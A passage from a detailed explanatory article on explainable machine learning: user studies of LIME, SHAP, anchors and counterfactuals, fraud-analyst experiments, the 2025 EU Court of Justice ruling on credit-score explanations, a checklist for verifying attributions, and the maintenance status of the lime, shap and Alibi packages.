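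People can also like an explanation without understanding it. In the interview study *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP plots, and many felt the plots matched their clinical experience, but one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations from a scheduling system, and nurses who used them more tended to be more satisfied. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone read the explanations correctly.

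### Explanations in prose

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph, or answer questions about a prediction in a chat. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a test of chat with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, using eleven facts such as income and credit history. They then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. Some examined the advice through a dashboard that offered SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying different inputs. Others got the same kinds of explanation through a chat, and in one version a language model wrote the replies.

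Chat users understood the model slightly better than dashboard users and trusted it more. But both groups clearly over-relied on the model, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored an explanation think they understand the model better than they do. If a bank employs loan officers to catch the model's mistakes, a more persuasive explanation could make them worse at that job.

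Other tests of prose explanations have measured only opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers were testing their own system on a few representative heartbeats and didn't measure whether the reports improved diagnoses.

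*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites SHAP, LIME or anchor explanations for engineers, domain experts or lay readers. A language model simulating these three kinds of reader rated the rewritten explanations on two medical datasets. Those based on SHAP scored 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, slightly ahead of those based on LIME or anchors. These scores are weak evidence of how doctors or patients would react, and Corrales and colleagues plan to test the system on people. They also cite a survey that found persistent problems with coherence and factual accuracy when language models write explanations.

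Readers may prefer words to charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records how the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. A bank that replaced its SHAP plots with text might therefore see trust rise even if the attributions stayed the same.

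### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

In a 2026 experiment, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved people's decisions. Two earlier studies of professional fraud analysts also separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model's prediction.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to review real online payments that were hard for a random forest in commercial use to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a package that uses Saabas's method.

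Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and 500 payments per condition. The second study used the real fraud rate of 15%, instead of the 50% used in the first. It also let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and added ten minutes to the decision time for each payment passed on. Two new conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

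| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and Tree SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
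| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter slowed them down again. No explanation improved their decisions, and random features worked about as well as real explanations.

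Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare, since someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would lose. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment, and that blocking a genuine customer costs 0.8 times the value. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest losses. They blocked fewer genuine customers than with the score alone, but caught 39% of the fraud instead of 49%. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they show how the choice of measure could reverse a study's rankings.

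The analysts did feel more confident with the real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with Tree SHAP and 36% with LIME. With the fake explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone. They could evidently tell that the fake explanations were worse, although the quality of their decisions did not drop.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate may have hurt the analysts' performance in 2021, because they expected most payments to be genuine. Each study had only three participants, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the changes in speed. The random explanations also came near the end, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

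Studies without a condition that shows only the model's score can overstate how much explanations help. In an earlier test by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model and SHAP explanations than without them. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the model's prediction alone might have helped just as much.

### Predicting what the model will do

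*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what an unfamiliar model will do, a more demanding test than Lundberg and Lee's in 2017. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about neural networks that classified people by income or film reviews as positive or negative.

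In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the other version, they saw a case and the model's output for it, and predicted the output after the researchers had altered the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The table combines both versions and gives 95% confidence intervals:

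| | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Change with LIME (percentage points) | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Change with anchors (percentage points) | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a clear improvement. Anchors may help too, but the study was too small to tell.

Anchors had done much better in their inventors' study of 26 students, who could answer "I don't know". That option suits a rule that covers only a few cases. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. They also made sure the model was wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model agreed.

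One film review shows how anchors and LIME can both fail. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The researchers changed three words, one of them from "bittersweet" to "teary", and the model then judged the review negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it gave no guidance on the changed review. LIME had a starting value of 0.91 and gave each of five words a weight below 0.04, which wrongly suggested that changing a few words would make no difference.

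Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions, which is another reason to be careful with the clinicians' ratings.

The explanations may contain information that people fail to use. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to predict the model's outputs for the income data. With 16 training examples, its accuracy was 82.3% without explanations, 89.2% with anchors and 94.2% with LIME. The students reached 81.9% with LIME, about the same as the algorithm without explanations. Unlike the algorithm, the students could forget what they had seen. They couldn't look back at the examples as they made their predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. People who can keep the explanations in front of them might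 do better.

### Finding faults

Data scientists often use these tools to look for problems in a model or its data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The researchers planted or asked about six common problems in a model that predicted income. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so predicted income jumped at 38. Five participants used SHAP plots, and the other six used plots from a generalised additive model, which people can read directly.

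On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the same type of government job appeared under three names. One participant using the additive model saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

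Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them false plots, in which the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than those who saw the real plots, but about as willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready to deploy. Participants who saw the real SHAP plots read them less accurately than those who saw the real plots from the additive model, and found the task more demanding. Some people trusted SHAP because it was popular. One participant in the first study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

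The 11 data scientists had questions that directed them to the features with problems. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens without such hints. They trained image models to rely on false cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In an experiment with 200 people, they warned one group that a dog-breed classifier might rely on a false cue and told the other group nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for use.

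| Explanation of the faulty model | Median rating, no warning | Median rating, warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, which highlights influential pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the output | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that only TCAV was effective, and only when people had been warned. Explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is neutral, not a rejection of the model. Among people who had no warning, influential training examples also lowered the rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so some of the doubt wasn't caused by the fault.

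The experiment didn't include LIME or SHAP, but any attribution can highlight only what is in the input. If an engineer looks only at X-rays without the tag, no attribution can point to it. Attributions can also raise false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods often highlighted it even for models that didn't rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some of them can reveal unsuspected cues.

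The snow in LIME's husky-or-wolf test was much easier to notice than a blurred background, and many of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanations. The attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. They advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue to explain inputs that contain the cue, for the class it is supposed to indicate.

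## Which method suits which purpose, and how should its output be checked?

The best method depends on the question. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, recommends a SHAP waterfall plot or LIME to show why a model gave one patient a certain risk, and partial dependence to show how a single variable affects risk across all patients. The table compares the main methods for explaining one prediction.

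| | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Tree SHAP | Anchors | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Which parts of this input move the output nearby? | How much did each feature add, compared with a reference? | Same as Kernel SHAP | Which features suffice for this prediction? | What would have to change? |
| **Access needed** | Black-box, plus training data for tables | Black-box, plus background data | White-box, tree models only | Black-box, plus training data for tables | Black-box, but many searches work badly without gradients |
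| **Data types** | Tables, text, images | Mainly tables | Tables | Tables, text, images | Mainly tables and images |
| **Exact or sampled** | Sampled | Sampled, but exact if it covers every subset and keeps every feature | Exact for the chosen mode | Sampled | Found by a search that may miss the nearest |
| **Main setting to choose** | Kernel width | Background data | Mode and background data | Precision threshold and perturbations | Distance measure and permitted changes |
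| **Typical failure** | One coefficient averages opposite effects | Impossible inputs affect the credit | Path-dependent values change with the order of splits | Very long or empty rules | Changes that the person can't make |

LIME and Kernel SHAP overlap the most. A SHAP value is easier to define, because it always refers to a stated reference, but LIME can need far fewer model runs. For a table with 1,000 columns and 100 background rows, a single forward and reverse pass of SHAP's permutation explainer takes about 200,000 model runs, while LIME takes 5,000 by default. Padmanabhan and colleagues also recommend LIME for data with very many features.

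### Debugging a tree model on tabular data

For an engineer who suspects a fault in the bank's gradient-boosted loan model, Tree SHAP is the best place to start. It doesn't sample subsets, so a strange value is more likely to come from the model or the data. It is also fast enough to explain thousands of predictions, including every one the model got wrong. She should supply background data so that the package uses the interventional mode. Sarpong and Commey recommend this mode as the default for tabular data, and they recommend also discussing the conditional version when two columns are functionally related.

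Scatter plots of SHAP values can reveal odd jumps, but Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often miss them. It may help to write down what each plot should look like before opening it.

Once a feature looks suspicious, the engineer can use an individual conditional expectation plot, covered in Padmanabhan and colleagues' primer, to see how the model responds to it. The plot draws a separate line for each person, showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies, while a partial dependence plot shows only the average. In the sickness model, adding a fever lowers the prediction by 3 for people with a cough and raises it by 5 for people without one.

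### Looking for a false cue in text or images

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a certain cue can test this without an explanation method. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", she could delete the word from posts about atheism, add it to posts about Christianity, and count how many predictions change.

If a user doesn't yet suspect particular words of influencing the model, LIME can help find candidates. The user should run it on many documents, including some that the model got wrong, and then test the words it highlights by editing them. Anchors can also suggest words to test, since a one-word rule is a strong hint that the model ignores the rest of the text. Sarpong and Commey point out that scores for single words miss the way words combine, so the edits should also cover phrases such as "not bad".

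LIME's superpixels suit image cues that occupy a region, such as snow, but not blur or colour tone. The explanation also depends on what replaces a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero reference almost always wrong for images, and prefer a blurred or average image.

Finding no sign of a suspected false cue is reassuring only if the method could have found it. An engineer can test this by planting a cue in the training data, training a second model on that data, and seeing whether the explanations reveal the cue. Sarpong and Commey find this especially useful for text, where many false cues are words or stock phrases that are easy to insert. The planted cue has to resemble the one the engineer is worried about, because LIME could find a planted hospital tag and still miss a blurred background.

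### Telling a refused applicant what would change the outcome

The applicant needs a counterfactual, because an attribution doesn't show how far her debt would have to fall. The bank should keep whatever she can't change fixed, aim for its real approval threshold plus a small margin, and run the model on every suggestion before sending it to her.

In the EU, she may also have a legal right to an explanation. In the European Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit.

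An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation didn't satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna asked the European Court what the company had to disclose. The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to hand over her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

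On 27 February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. According to the court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

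A bare list of attributions probably wouldn't satisfy the judgment, though the judgment doesn't discuss LIME or SHAP. "Debt −0.30, income −0.10" shows the applicant which data counted most, but not what the −0.30 is relative to, what threshold the bank applied or what would have changed the result. The Austrian court found "equal weighting" insufficient, although that also described how much each factor counted. The words "actually applied" also pose a problem for LIME, because a poorly fitting surrogate describes a procedure the bank didn't use.

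A counterfactual comes closer, since the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. But the Court did not require one, and a counterfactual that changes only the debt leaves out the other data the bank used. It seems safer for the bank to list the data it used, describe the main reasons in words, state what it compared her with, and add one or two tested counterfactuals.

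Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, also read the ruling as pointing towards counterfactuals. They warn that if only the scoring company can run the model, it can choose examples that make its decisions look good, and neither the customer nor an outside observer could easily tell. They propose giving a neutral public body access to the model so that it can produce standardised explanations on request. As a narrower safeguard, the ruling itself requires a company that claims trade secrecy to show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

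Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations such as weights and attribution scores help developers but are the wrong thing to give a customer, who needs a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the argument connecting them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point, credited to Edwards and Veale, that even an accurate attribution isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

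A justification would be easier to contest than a list of numbers. But a bank could write a convincing one that has little to do with why its model rejected the applicant, so the justification would still need to be checked against a faithful account of the model.

Besides the GDPR, the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, for certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Górski argues that the AI Act's right doesn't apply to consumer credit, because it applies only where no other EU law provides one, and the Consumer Credit Directive already requires lenders to explain automated assessments.

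### Documenting a model for an auditor

An auditor wants to know how heavily the model relies on each feature, and must be able to repeat the analysis. For a tree model, interventional Tree SHAP over a large sample of applicants is a good basis. The auditor should run it herself if possible, because a developer can rig a model so that its explanations look fair. If the protected characteristic is one of the inputs, she should also change it on real records and see which decisions change.

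Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The table shows how they fill it in for a credit model:

| What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Model, output and input | Gradient-boosted trees, probability of default, one record |
| Features, grouping and display | The dataset's 14 columns |
| Reference | 1,000 rows of training data |
| Value function or perturbations | Interventional |
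| Path or sampling strategy | Exact tree calculation |
| Mathematical properties | Local accuracy, symmetry, consistency and others |
| Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| Sanity check | Attributions have little similarity to those for a randomised model |
| Fidelity and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

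The example is short enough to be practical, but an auditor could object to it on two points. "No sampling error" is true only for those 1,000 rows. With 1,000 randomly drawn background patients, the SHAP value of −0.5 for the patient's fever would vary from one draw to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The example also gives no measure of stability, although the checklist requires one.

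Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers only attributions, so for an anchor, the bank should also record the precision threshold, the estimated precision and coverage, and how it generated the perturbations. For a counterfactual, it should record the distance measure, the target probability and the features it held fixed.

### Checking an explanation, step by step

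Most of the checklist can also be used to test whether an explanation is sound. The checks below start with those that take the least effort, and doing the earlier ones makes each later one easier to interpret.

1. State which output the explanation refers to. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain one heart patient with SHAP values that add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, and describe this as a risk about 36% lower than average. Both figures fit an average risk of 53% and a prediction of 34%. If the −0.19 were in log-odds, the prediction would be 48%.

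2. Record the background data, the kernel width, the other settings and the package version. Without the reference, nobody can tell what an attribution compares the person with. Users should also check how many background rows the package really used. According to SHAP's release notes, since version 0.52.0 the package has logged a message when it uses only a sample of them.

3. Rerun the explanation with at least ten new random seeds. This shows how much of it is due to chance, which the user has to know before comparing settings or methods. For Tree SHAP in interventional mode, draw new background rows instead. If the sign or rank of an important feature changes, use more samples.

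4. Vary the settings within a reasonable range, for example by halving and doubling LIME's kernel width or using a second background population. A conclusion that survives is safer to report. If a sign flips, the user has to decide which comparison the reader needs. Sarpong and Commey don't count dependence on the reference as a failure, unless the researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct one.

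5. Measure fidelity on perturbations that the method didn't use for fitting. A surrogate can fit its own samples well by chance, particularly when it has many features and few samples.

6. Change the top features and watch the prediction. This tests the model directly, and it catches readers who have mistaken credit for the effect of a change. The new values should be realistic, because a prediction may also move simply because the input has become strange. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features provides a comparison. For an anchor, find real people who satisfy the rule and count how many get the same prediction.

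7. Run the whole procedure on a model whose answer is known, such as a linear score that ignores one column. This can expose mistakes in the code, such as mislabelled columns, that every other check might miss. Then explain a model trained on shuffled outcomes. If its explanations look much like the original ones, they don't depend on what the model learned.

The fidelity check in step 5 can use *infidelity*, the measure in Sarpong and Commey's credit example. It compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the change that occurs, and averages the squared difference. For removing features from an input, we can write it as

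$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{R}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-R})\bigr]\Bigr)^2,$$

where $R$ is a set of removed features, $x_{-R}$ is the input without them, and $n$ is the number of sets tried.

SHAP values of +1 and +1 imply that the patient's score will fall by 1 if we remove either the fever or the cough, and by 2 if we remove both. The score actually rises by 3 when we remove either symptom and falls by 2 when we remove both, so the infidelity is (16 + 16 + 0)/3 = 10.7. LIME's default coefficients of +0.13 give an infidelity of 7.5. The lowest possible value for any pair of numbers is 7.1, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A high infidelity can therefore mean that the model has strong interactions that no attribution could represent. In that case the user should look at SHAP interaction values or show the reader several altered inputs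 with their predictions.

The error in the credit example is larger than its infidelity of 0.012 might suggest. By the same calculation, the typical error is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points in the probability of default. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the probability changed in the test.

If two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and references, and then measuring each method's error against a run with far more samples. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if everything matches.

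### Recent head-to-head scores

Published comparisons are a weak basis for choosing a method because they are small and their results depend on the measure. Corrales and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and anchors on 100 cases from each of two medical datasets, using a neural network for heart disease and a random forest for thyroid cancer. Lower scores are better for infidelity and for the Lipschitz measure of instability. Complexity is roughly the number of features needed to change the prediction.

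| | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, heart | | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Infidelity, thyroid | | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Instability, heart | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.76 |
| Instability, thyroid | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| Complexity, heart | 3.5 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Complexity, thyroid | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Corrales and colleagues conclude that LIME has the best balance of fidelity and stability. The thyroid data support this for fidelity, but anchors were slightly more stable. On the heart data, the 0.06 gap in infidelity could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviation between cases was about 0.4. An anchor is a rule without numerical attributions, so its stability score also depends on how the researchers converted it into numbers.

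Their system uses scores like these to pick a method automatically for each case. This could be confusing in a bank, because one applicant might get a rule and the next a list of attributions, even though both asked the same question.

*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) converts LIME and SHAP attributions into if-then rules and compares them with anchors. It reports that the rules perform comparably to anchors, have wider coverage and scale better to long series. Searching for anchors takes a lot of computation on such data because every time step can supply another condition. The comparison favours the paper's own method, but it suggests that someone who wants rules for long recordings doesn't have to start with anchors.

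### Upkeep and licences of the packages

A user who has settled on a method also needs software that still works:

| | lime | shap | Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of latest release | 2020 | 2026 | 2024 |
| Licence | BSD | MIT | Business Source License |
| Free for commercial production use | Yes | Yes | Only up to version 0.9.4 |

piwheels lists no release of lime after June 2020. The project's code repository had 124 open issues in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and its last change dated from July 2024. The lack of releases has one advantage, which is that mathematical analyses of the 2020 defaults still describe the package people install today. But users shouldn't count on anyone fixing a conflict with newer versions of Python or other libraries. PyPI's *lime 0.2.0.1* lists the BSD licence, so a company can maintain its own copy.

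SHAP is much better maintained, and some of its fixes change the values it reports. Version 0.47.1, from March 2025, corrected the SHAP values for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn. Version 0.52.0 fixed a bug in the GPU implementation of Tree SHAP that could send missing values down a different branch from the one the model used. Anyone who relies on older results from these cases should recompute them. Updates can also break existing code. Version 0.45.0, for example, changed the format of the results for models with several outputs.

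Lundberg lists Python 3.11 as the minimum for SHAP 0.51.0, and Alibi lists no Python version newer than 3.11. Alibi also relies on an older SHAP release, so anyone who wants both its SHAP explainers and the current SHAP package needs separate environments. The SHAP package is the better choice for SHAP values alone. Alibi is worth the extra setup mainly for its anchors and counterfactuals.
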